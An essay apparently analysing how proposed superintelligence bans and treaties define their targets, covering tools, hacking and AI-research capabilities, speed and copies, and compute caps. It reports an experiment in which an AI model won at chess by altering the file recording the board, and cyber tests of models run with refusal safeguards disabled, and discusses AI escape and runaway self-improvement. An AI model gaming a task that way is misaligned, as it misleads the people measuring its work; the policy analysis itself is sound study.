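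Prosecution seems very unlikely in such a case, but a bank's lawyers have to advise on the law as written. Parliament could fix the problem by limiting the definition to AIs that can spend the money on resources they choose. This is closer to the real worry, an AI that pays for its own servers and hires people to help it. Exempting programs that trade in only one market would be less safe, because an AI could make plenty of money in one market.

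ESM3 is less likely to have the relevant precursor skill, which is designing high-risk technology independently. A scientist using ESM3 normally specifies what the protein should do, chooses among the results and tests them in a laboratory, which gives the scientist meaningful control on almost any reading of that phrase.

### Where does a system end?

A general model that plays mediocre chess can beat any human if it passes each position to Stockfish and plays the move it gets back. Developers build many AI products in roughly this way. Aguirre describes them as a core model with several narrower models around it, tools such as web search, and software (often called scaffolding) that connects the parts. If the law treats all this as one system, that system outperforms every human at chess, and also at predicting protein shapes if it has access to AlphaFold.

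Suppose the model always knows when to use a tool. Its score on each task is then whichever is higher, its own or the best tool's:

a(t) = max(model's own score, best tool's score).

Adding tools can therefore raise the share of tasks at which the system beats people, but never lower it. Suppose a list contains 1,000 tasks and a model beats people at 480 of them. Its developer connects it to 60 narrow programs, 40 of which each beat people at a different task where the model fell short. The combination now beats people at 520 tasks. Under a definition that requires "most" tasks, the combination is a superintelligence, even though none of the 61 programs is one on its own.

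Being able to do 40 extra tasks would rarely push a model over the Statement's "essentially all" threshold, because the model would already have to be very close to it. Some models may soon be close to the lower thresholds, if they haven't crossed them already. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. Axios reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

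None of the proposals specifies whether tools count as part of the system. The US summary comes closest, because it includes systems that can easily be modified to have the necessary capabilities. Anyone can download Stockfish, and a competent programmer could connect it to a general model in an afternoon. On this reading, a developer's model has the abilities of every freely available tool, whether or not the developer has connected any of them. A lawful model could therefore become unlawful when someone else releases a new tool, such as a good program for designing bridges.

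It is just as unclear whether the people being compared with the AI may use tools too. A club player who copies Stockfish's moves plays as well as an AI that does the same. If people may use tools, neither side outperforms the other at chess, and much of the AI's apparent advantage disappears. Comparing the AI with people who have tools is probably better suited to a law about who holds power in the world, since the people a superintelligence might threaten have computers too. But it would make the definition harder to apply, because the human standard would rise whenever software improved.

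Testers would at least have to specify in advance which tools a system may use. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o1-preview model was told to beat the chess engine Stockfish. In some games it won by altering the file that recorded the position of the pieces, so those games did not measure its skill at chess.

Definitions based on consequences mostly avoid this problem. Under the British bill or the MIRI treaty, a court or an official would consider what damage the whole combination could do, and it would matter little which part supplied which skill. But giving a model tools doesn't count towards the treaty's computation limits, because a training run has to alter an AI's parameters and connecting a model to a chess engine doesn't.

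Aguirre proposes a way of counting computation that does include tools. For any output, such as an answer or a decision, officials would add up all the computation that could have affected it. This includes training every network involved, preparing their data, and running larger models whose outputs they learned from. The count stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. Stockfish would have a larger total under this method than if it were counted alone, because the total would include the training of Leela Chess Zero, whose outputs Stockfish learned from.

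The method prevents a developer from splitting one enormous model into several smaller ones, but it is not much use for detecting new abilities. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Add ESM3, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2, and the total is

2 × 10^25 + 1.07 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^23 + 3 × 10^21 ≈ 2.14 × 10^25.

The model has gained superhuman ability at Go and in protein science, and the official figure has risen by 7%.

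### Aguirre's test: autonomy, generality and intelligence

The essay also suggests separating narrow systems from dangerous ones by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre argues that the worst risks come from AI that combines all three, and wants to reserve the strictest rules for systems that are strong in each.

He defines the terms in an appendix. A system has strong autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out tasks with many steps or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developers did not specifically train it for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. It has strong intelligence if it performs as well as human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

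A system's tier depends on how many of these properties it has. Aguirre's own examples include AlphaFold, MuZero and trading bots. This table classifies the other cases using his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| ESM3 | No | Probably not | Yes | 1 |
| Trading software | Yes | No | If it matches expert traders | 1 or 2 |
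| MuZero | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| General agent with all these tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

A developer could train a tier 1 system without telling anyone but, depending on the risk, might need official approval to release it. In tier 2, the developer would have to register with a national authority before training, then pass independent audits and get a safety case approved before release. In tier 3, the authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began. Tier 4 would prohibit any model that takes more than 10^27 operations to train or runs at more than 10^20 operations per second, until an international agreement lifts the cap.

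Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm, even if they had taken care. A developer could avoid this stricter liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used far less computation than the caps allow. Every narrow system discussed here would meet at least one of these conditions.

This test works better for science than the treaty's rules do. ESM3 and AlphaFold go into a low tier because of their own properties, so their developers don't have to ask two governments for an exception. The test also addresses the tool problem. AlphaFold on its own stays in tier 1, but connecting it to an autonomous general agent produces a tier 3 system, if the agent wasn't one already.

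Some of the results are odd, however. A good trading program would face stricter rules than AlphaFold, although Aguirre gives an auction-bidding bot as an example of the least worrying kind of AI. This is because he judges intelligence by whether a system matches an expert at its best task, and plenty of commercial software does. MuZero's place in tier 2 is also doubtful. DeepMind's method is general, but each trained copy plays one game, so a regulator who looked at the copies would put them in tier 1 with Stockfish. Aguirre would also make exceptions, suggesting that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

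His test also relies on the properties staying separate, which he admits may be difficult because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. For example, a self-driving car needs a lot of general knowledge about the world to drive safely in every situation, even though driving looks like a narrow task.

Future scientific tools may be harder to classify than AlphaFold for the same reason. Aguirre expects that if governments capped training, developers might spend perhaps half of their allowance on a general model and the rest on making it superhuman in a narrow range of tasks. A chemistry system built this way could also write software and draft contracts at close to human level. It would be in tier 2, or in tier 3 if someone could easily make it act on its own. The Statement would allow it, since it would be superhuman at only a few things. Under the US summary of 3 September, it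 could be illegal because of the general model inside it, not its skill at chemistry.

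## Would they miss a system that is superhuman only at something dangerous?

The Statement would miss an AI that is superhuman only at hacking, designing pathogens, persuasion or AI research. The more detailed proposals would cover some of these systems, but mostly through their rules on precursors rather than their definitions of superintelligence.

Suppose four AI systems each far exceed every human in one of these fields and do worse than an ordinary adult at everything else. None comes close to outperforming people at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, so none is superintelligent in the Statement's sense, however much damage it could do. The other texts give mixed results.

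| | Hacking | Pathogen design | Persuasion | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | No | No | No | No |
| US bill | Only if it could disempower humanity | Precursor list | Precursor list, if it deceives people | Precursor list, if it can modify itself |
| *A Narrow Path* | Rule against escape | Probably no rule | Safety case, if unbounded | Rule against AIs improving AIs |
| British bill | Section 3 or section 5 | Section 5 | Section 5, perhaps section 3 | Section 6 |
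| MIRI treaty | Probably not | Only if it could also carry out an attack | Probably not | Article VIII |

### Gaps in the clauses

The US bill's comparison with people doesn't cover the four systems, because one field is neither "a broad range" nor "most". Its disempowerment part might cover the hacking system, since an AI that can break into any network could plausibly undermine a government. The bill's precursor list, as Roll Call describes it, doesn't include hacking.

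The phrase "can easily be modified" in the summary of 3 September applies oddly to a system that is superhuman only at improving AI. Such a system could modify itself, and it might easily make a change that would take a human team months.

ControlAI's plan would forbid any AI capable of breaking out of its environment, which would surely include a superhuman hacker. The plan is weaker on pathogens. Its rule on unbounded AI wouldn't apply to a program that can only design viruses, because such a program is "bounded" in the plan's sense.

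The British bill covers more of these systems than the other proposals do. An AI that could disable police and military networks would probably meet the definition in section 3. An AI that designs pathogens fits it less well, because the damage has to come from defeating human authorities, and a prosecutor would have to argue that an epidemic does this by incapacitating soldiers and police. Section 5 covers pathogen design more directly, but only if the AI can do it independently. A program that only assists an expert virologist could be extremely dangerous without having this precursor skill.

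ControlAI's draft also restricts making these systems much more than using them. Section 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate an AI only if it is a superintelligence. A British company could rent a foreign model with superhuman hacking ability without breaking this law, unless the model also met the definition of superintelligence in section 3. Ordinary criminal law would still punish any break-ins.

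The MIRI treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan *and* carry out humanity's destruction. A system that could design a deadly virus but not organise its production and release wouldn't meet that definition. The treaty's compute limits may not catch it either, since a system that took no more computation to train than AlphaFold 2 would need no approval. The exemption for research on particular applications could also protect its developers, as long as their methods didn't advance general abilities.

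Scher and colleagues knowingly accept part of this gap. They list cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the risks of advanced AI, but think that "humanity can probably survive them", whereas an AI that permanently took power from people would leave no second chance. They also expect a halt to reduce misuse. It would reduce misuse that requires large general models, but would do much less to prevent misuse of small specialised models.

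### The Astra models and the hardest test network

The AI models most capable of hacking in late 2026 are general models. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as a leading model in science, software engineering and professional work as well as cybersecurity, and reports that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested this model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's earlier test networks contained a weakness for the AI to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberate way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building and securing the network with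 the security firm SpecterOps. The models worked without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a well-defended company.

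Twelve successes out of twelve are also less conclusive than they look. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, and all the runs were on one network. But the trend is hard to dismiss, because no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network before April.

Outside testers were slightly more cautious about the earlier Astra model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weak evasion would matter more on a network with people defending it, so the two sets of results are compatible.

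Under the Statement, all this counts as progress on one kind of task. Under the British bill, Astra would almost certainly have the cyberattack skill, and going from no successes to a success in every completed run would be a material improvement on any reading. If OpenAI had trained Astra in Britain with the bill in force, a court would have had to presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. It is much less clear that Astra meets section 3, because a company network is not the army or the police. If it did, the institute's own staff could commit an offence by testing it, because the ban on operating a superintelligence binds the Crown and that part of the draft makes no exception for testers.

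The compute rules in the MIRI treaty and the US bill would very probably cover Astra too, because leading general models take so much computation to train. The same rules would miss a small model that was just as good at hacking.

### Can AI already choose experiments better than experts?

AI research involves writing code, but also deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Researchers call this second ability taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of taste that concerns experiments. They wrote eight research problems on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A model or a human expert described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one each time, then wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the result. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours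 overall.

The 24 experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. A model's score is

expert's chip time ÷ model's chip time

to reach the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, a general model from Anthropic, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled every 14.6 months.

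On a typical problem, Opus 5.5 beat the best of about three experts, which is much less than outperforming all humans. The problems were small and had quick, clear scores, unlike much of the work in a leading laboratory. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. They didn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

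An AI judge examined 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. This is some evidence that the models' progress so far comes from combining and adjusting known methods. But the experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the result may be due as much to small problems and short deadlines as to the limits of AI.

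The British bill would treat this ability differently from hacking. In the TasteVal experiments, one AI chose what to try and another tried it, without a person approving each stage. This process closely resembles the automated research that section 6 describes. Jaffe and Sherburn were measuring the ability, whereas section 6 concerns the aim of *enabling* it. However, they also built a version of their software that made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. This version seemed to make the model 1.38 times as efficient, though again this could be chance. A prosecutor could argue that this part of the study went beyond measurement.

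### Why AI research is a special case

A system that is superhuman only at hacking does not gain other abilities by breaking into networks, but one that is superhuman only at AI research could design a successor that is superhuman at everything. The first research system might meet none of the definitions of superintelligence, while its successor might meet all of them. A ban that applied only to the successor would have failed by the time the successor existed.

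Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". They imagine someone running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think anyone who started such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

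The process could also accelerate. Suppose the first AI researcher needs 12 months to build its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. The total time for all the generations is then

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

If officials noticed the problem when the first successor appeared, every later generation would arrive within the following year. This assumes that each improvement is as easy to find as the last, which is doubtful, and that the AIs never have to wait for experiments to finish.

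Experiments take computing power, so limits on chips would slow the process. But Jaffe and Sherburn point out that doubling a researcher's experimental taste has the same effect as doubling the computing power for experiments. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could therefore keep speeding up as its AI researcher improved.

To see how much this might matter, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The model's probability that better taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The results assume that taste improves at the same rate in large laboratories as it did on eight small problems.

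A defender of the Statement could answer that it already covers automated research, because it would prohibit the *development* of superintelligence and not just the finished system. A company that told its AI to build a superintelligence would clearly be developing one. But a company could ask its AI for a slightly better model, then ask that model for another, and eventually reach superintelligence without ever explicitly aiming for it. ControlAI and MIRI avoid this problem by restricting the research itself.

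### Should hacking and weapons have their own rules?

Hendrycks and colleagues favour treating AI systems skilled at hacking or virology separately from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rival states to deter each other from racing towards superintelligence by threatening sabotage. To keep dangerous skills from terrorists, they would track advanced chips, protect models from theft and have companies build in safeguards against misuse. Protection from theft matters because a thief could remove the safeguards, leaving a model like the version of Astra that the AI Security Institute tested.

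They also give a political reason not to tie a halt to abilities such as hacking. Armed forces want those abilities. The United States and China might conceivably agree not to build a machine that could destroy them both, but neither is likely to give up better hacking tools at the same time. A treaty that defined superintelligence to include such tools would therefore be harder to agree on. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't endorse a treaty that left those tools out either, because they doubt that any voluntary halt would last.

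Some of the resistance is about language. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, objects to using the word for AI that is merely better than most people at specific tasks, and asks whether the chess computer Deep Blue would then have been a superintelligence. Toner (2026), writing about the term AGI rather than bans, recommends being as specific as possible about the change one has in mind. A legislator who applied this advice to concerns about hacking would write a law specifically about hacking.

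OpenAI's safety policy shows what such a rule might look like. A model reaches the policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and the AI Security Institute's results support it. People can argue about what counts as well protected, but testers can investigate that without deciding whether Astra is smarter than humanity. A law could use similar wording and leave the rating to someone other than the developer.

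Under the British bill, an engineer could face life imprisonment for improving a program that finds security holes. An MP who would gladly ban machines that could overpower the army might hesitate to support that. ControlAI argues for including hacking because greater skill at it is a sign of approaching superintelligence. The argument has some merit, since an AI that can break into networks is harder to contain. But the ban could leave out hacking with little loss if a separate law restricted hacking systems, with lower penalties and a licence for defensive work.

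Automated AI research is harder to leave to another law. Even if a country banned superintelligence and regulated hacking and pathogen design perfectly, a laboratory could still lawfully have an AI work on its own successor. Drafters who prefer the Statement's narrow definition could keep it and add a separate offence for automated research, as ControlAI did in section 14.

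## Do speed, collective and quality superintelligence need separate treatment?

An AI could gain an enormous advantage over people without any skill they lack. It might think about as well as a competent professional but much faster, or run as thousands of copies that work together. None of the proposals' central definitions mentions speed or the number of copies. A ban could cover both without a separate definition for each, but it would have to specify how much time the AI and the people it is compared with get for each task, and when copies of a model count as one system.

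### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reading notes, quotes the definition of each:

- Speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
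- Quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom uses "much faster" to mean something like several factors of ten. His simplest example is a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, doubts that speed alone is much of an advantage. He notes that fast trading programs have made fortunes, but says a very fast teacher or diplomat would probably not be a great success. The teacher is a good example because pupils learn at their own pace however fast the teacher thinks.

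To illustrate collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. He says that a 50% rise in the Earth's population would fall far short of collective superintelligence.

Quality is the hardest form to define, since nobody has met a mind that is better than ours in kind. Bostrom illustrates it by comparing people with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, but they have no complex language and can't make long-term plans. More elephants, or faster-thinking ones, would still lack these abilities. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above elephants.

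### Can each form create the others?

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. A fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better mind, and a large enough collective could divide up the same work. He therefore thinks all three have equal indirect reach, meaning what they could achieve by first building something else. Their direct reach, meaning what they can do as they are, differs. Speed superintelligence is suited to long series of steps that each depend on the last, and collective superintelligence to work that splits into separate parts. Quality superintelligence might solve problems beyond the direct reach of the other two, however fast or large they were.

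If this is right, a ban on only one form would fail, because a lawful superintelligence of another form could build the forbidden one. But the qualifier "over time" weakens the claim. Bostrom puts present-day humanity in the same class, assuming that people can eventually build a superintelligence, so by this reasoning a large university has the same indirect reach as a superintelligence. A legislator needs to know how long one form would take to build another, and Bostrom says only that a superintelligence would do it sooner than people would.

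How much sooner depends partly on waiting. Suppose human researchers would need 20 years to build a quality superintelligence, of which they would spend 15 years thinking and 5 waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast would need

15 ÷ 50 + 5 = 5.3 years.

It would finish less than four times as fast as people, and even faster thinking could not bring the total below five years. A government that was counting on 20 years would still be badly surprised.

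Wilks finds it odd to expect that much faster thought would lead to better thought. He points out that processors have become far faster, but AI improved because of better theories and algorithms and larger machines. A faster chip doesn't invent anything, but Bostrom's fast mind can do everything a human can, including AI research, so it could work out the better theories itself. Wilks also accepts that larger machines let researchers carry out computations they had previously only imagined, which is a case of quantity leading to quality.

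The step from collective to quality superintelligence is more doubtful. Bostrom concedes that any number of ordinary minds may be unable to solve some problems, because nobody can break them into parts and check each part separately. He suggests that some scientific breakthroughs are like this. If designing a better mind is also like this, a collective could fail to do it.

Human science offers some evidence that 10,000 extra researchers would produce far less than 10,000 times the progress, though people disagree about why. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said each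 new experiment had to be much harder than the last.

AI researchers may do better than this suggests. They can often test an improvement to a training method quickly and separately from other improvements, and groups do that kind of work well. Copies of an AI would also avoid some problems that human scientists have, such as being able to read only a small fraction of what their colleagues publish. Bostrom notes that the copies could share a single goal and exchange memories, so that each of a billion copies knew what all the others had learned in the past hour.

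Bostrom's claim is therefore plausible for AI, at least if the AI can do research. It is a reason to cover all three forms, but it doesn't show that they are equally urgent.

### A professional who works 50 times as fast

Suppose a company trains an AI that does every kind of cognitive work exactly as well as a competent professional, but 50 times as fast. If it kept office hours, it would finish a year's work in

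52 weeks ÷ 50 ≈ 1 week.

It doesn't need evenings or weekends, so in practice it could finish in less than two days. The company then runs 10,000 copies. Even in office hours, they would do

10,000 × 50 = 500,000 person-years of work a year,

as much as half a million full-time employees.

By Bostrom's definitions, this is not a speed, collective or quality superintelligence. A 50-fold speedup is less than the several factors of ten that speed superintelligence requires, half a million extra workers add very little to a world of eight billion people, and each copy thinks no better than a professional. But the company could outwork almost any rival or government ministry, and many supporters of a ban would want to stop it.

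Whether the proposals would do so depends partly on time limits. The Statement refers to outperforming all humans at cognitive tasks but doesn't specify how long the AI or the humans get. Both scores in the inequality comparing AI with humans depend on the time allowed. These invented scores, out of 100, are for writing a legal opinion on a difficult case.

| Time allowed | Competent professional | Best human | The AI |
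|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| One working week | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| One working year | 80 | 95 | 82 |

The AI does roughly a week of the professional's work in an hour, a year's work in a week, and 50 years' work in a year, but by then extra time hardly helps. It easily beats everyone when the limit is an hour, but loses to the best human when the limit is a week or a year. A regulator would therefore call it superintelligent at this task only if the tests were short.

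Exams have short time limits because examiners are busy, which is not a good reason for a law to do the same. The projects that a ban's supporters fear, such as planning a takeover, might take people months or years. But an AI that finished its plan in a week would have a large advantage over opponents who needed a year, even if their plan was eventually better. A reasonable compromise would be to give the AI and the people it is compared with the time a professional normally takes for the task, and to test separately how quickly the AI reaches a professional standard.

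For testers, the time a system takes to finish a task to a given standard is a safer measure of speed than its clock speed or token output. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls such comparisons sloppy, because clock speed doesn't measure how much computation a thought requires. Aguirre estimates that a model needs to produce about seven tokens, or fragments of words, a second to keep up with human thought. At 50 times human speed, it would produce 350. But some models write pages of working before they answer, so counting tokens can mislead too.

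### Does "an AI system" mean one copy or all 10,000?

A single copy couldn't design an airliner in any reasonable time, but 10,000 copies might. If an aircraft manufacturer has 150,000 employees, the copies do more than three times as much work in a year as all of those employees together. The copies would therefore beat any individual at designing an airliner, as the manufacturer already does. Whether they would also beat the manufacturer depends on how well they divide the work and how long both have to wait for wind-tunnel tests.

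The following table shows how the proposals would classify the AI. "Short" means a time limit of about an hour.

| Definition | One copy, no time limit | One copy, short time limit | 10,000 copies as one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all tasks | No | Probably | Probably against individuals; not against humanity jointly |
| US summary of 3 September: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
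| US bill of 23 September, in Stan's paraphrase: beats humans in most domains or tasks | Yes against ordinary adults; no against professionals | Yes | Yes |
| ControlAI's strategy: more intelligent than all of humanity combined | No | No | No |
| British bill: serious damage to national security by overcoming human authorities | Unlikely | Unlikely | Plausibly |
| MIRI treaty: could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | No | No | Possibly |

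The US summary would cover the AI before anyone made it faster or copied it, because a system only has to match people to qualify. Whether the other comparison definitions would cover the AI depends on how one reads them.

A definition of superintelligence would be very easy to meet if it compared a whole deployment with one person. A bank's customer-service chatbots together answer more letters in an hour than any human could. If volume counted as performance, they would be superhuman at correspondence, even if none of their replies was better than an ordinary clerk's. A law that counts the combined performance of many copies should compare it with that of an organisation.

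Definitions based on consequences don't need an artificial time limit, since an attack and the response to it happen in real time. Speed counts if it lets the AI do damage before the police or army can react. But these definitions still need a rule about copies. Suppose one copy of an AI could disable the computers of only one police station, while 10,000 copies could disable those of every station in Britain at once. Under the British bill, the AI might be lawful if "system" means one copy and a superintelligence if it means all of them. Under the second reading, an operator could turn a lawful AI into a superintelligence by renting servers to run more copies.

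### Numbers, speed and quality in two recent proofs

In December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital (2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Mathematics suits such teams because agents can work on separate steps and a computer can check the results. A regulator comparing this achievement with human ability would have to decide whether to credit a single agent, the whole team, or the team together with Pagano. It would be odd to say that the AI had outperformed all humans when a human was guiding it.

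The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell quality from speed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". "Outpaced" describes a difference in speed, but the best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, which suggests that they needed more than extra time.

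The length of the proof seems to favour speed. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof-checking software, certified 17 million lines of code. Someone who read a line every ten seconds would need

17,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 47,000 hours,

or about 23 working years. Perhaps Claude simply tried and checked a vast number of steps, each of which a good mathematician could have managed. But Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in about five weeks. Most of the original length was therefore inessential. What matters is whether a person would ever have had the central ideas.

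There is even an argument that quality superintelligence is just a form of speed superintelligence. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can do, so in principle a quality superintelligence only reaches the same results sooner. In practice the person might need longer than the age of the universe. To separate the two forms in a real case, a court would have to know what human mathematicians would have found in another hundred or thousand years, which is a good reason not to make anyone's guilt depend on the difference.

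### Why limits on training miss speed and numbers

A trained model is a file, so its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The owner can also make each copy faster with better chips or more efficient software. Neither requires another training run, so a limit on training computation applies equally to a company that runs one copy and a company that runs 10,000.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "focuses on preventing training" and that controls on inference would be more invasive. Their treaty would let the owner of a declared data centre run an existing model at any speed and in any number of copies, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips weren't doing anything forbidden.

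This is safe only if existing models remain harmless in large numbers. Scher and colleagues also recognise that models such as OpenAI's o-series perform better when they use more computation to answer. They see this as an early sign that AI progress may come to depend less on large training runs, but they think the treaty would probably still work if governments adopted it soon.

*A Narrow Path* comes closer to limiting inference. It would require a licence for data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations per second, whether they are training models or running them. The British bill would require records from suppliers of computing power, which might show that one customer was running 10,000 copies of a model but wouldn't prevent it.

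### How a limit on inference would work, and what it would cost

Aguirre's cap of 10^20 operations per second explicitly limits the computation used to run AI. It would apply to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", so linked copies would count together.

He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to produce text at human speed. If the fast AI is similar, one copy at 50 times human speed needs 5 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^17, far below the cap. All the copies together need

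10,000 × (5 × 10^16 to 5 × 10^17) = 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 operations per second,

which is 5 to 50 times the cap. The company could lawfully link between 200 and 2,000 copies. Those would still do the work of 10,000 to 100,000 people, so the cap would prevent an AI workforce the size of a small country's but not one the size of a large corporation's.

The cap would restrict some models much more than others. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 operations on each puzzle in a reasoning test, while a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds. To work at human speed, o3 would therefore have needed around 10^20 operations per second, which is the entire cap. The same cap would let a simpler text model run at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. These estimates date from early 2025, and better algorithms reduce the computation a task needs. Aguirre accepts that governments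 might have to lower the cap for this reason, and that the amount of computation might eventually become almost irrelevant.

He would enforce the cap partly through the chips. Manufacturers could give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, or a meter that stops it after a set number of operations until an official system renews its permission. Operators would have to report any model running at more than 10^18 operations per second, which takes about 1,000 H100 chips.

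Limits on connections between chips would probably work better against training than against a team of AI agents. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data very quickly, while agents can cooperate by sending short messages over an ordinary internet connection.

The cost to ordinary users depends on how officials count. Under Aguirre's full definition, which counts the computation behind each output separately, a million unrelated conversations with a chatbot would be a million small systems, all far below the cap. But he also offers a shortcut, in which a model's rate is roughly the total speed of the cluster of chips that runs it. If each conversation takes 3 × 10^15 operations per second, the shortcut would put a chatbot over the cap at

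10^20 ÷ (3 × 10^15) ≈ 33,000 simultaneous conversations.

A popular chatbot has many more users than that. Its owner would have to turn people away, slow down the answers or divide the service among separate clusters, and none of these changes would make anyone safer.

Officials should therefore use the full definition, but it is harder to check. Aguirre hopes they could rely on reports of how much computation each operator uses, without inspecting data or models. But the number of operations is the same whether 10,000 copies are helping 10,000 customers or working together on one project. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know something about how the copies communicate, and perhaps what they are doing. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance, which would be stronger against this kind of inspection than against reports of computation alone.

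### Drexler's bounded specialists

Drexler, an engineer then writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) that people could get superintelligent problem-solving from many specialised programs, without a superintelligent agent. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly a program can be written.

The method starts with a powerful AI that can improve other AIs. Developers ask it for the smallest possible program that can still learn any subject. To become that small, the program has to discard almost all its knowledge of the world, including any plans for acting in it. The developers then copy this program and train each copy in one field, controlling what information it receives. An aircraft-design system might include specialists in structures, heat and airflow that have no information about politics or human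 language. Another program translates between the specialists and their users. Each specialist solves the problem it is given, returns the answer, and doesn't need to retain anything between jobs.

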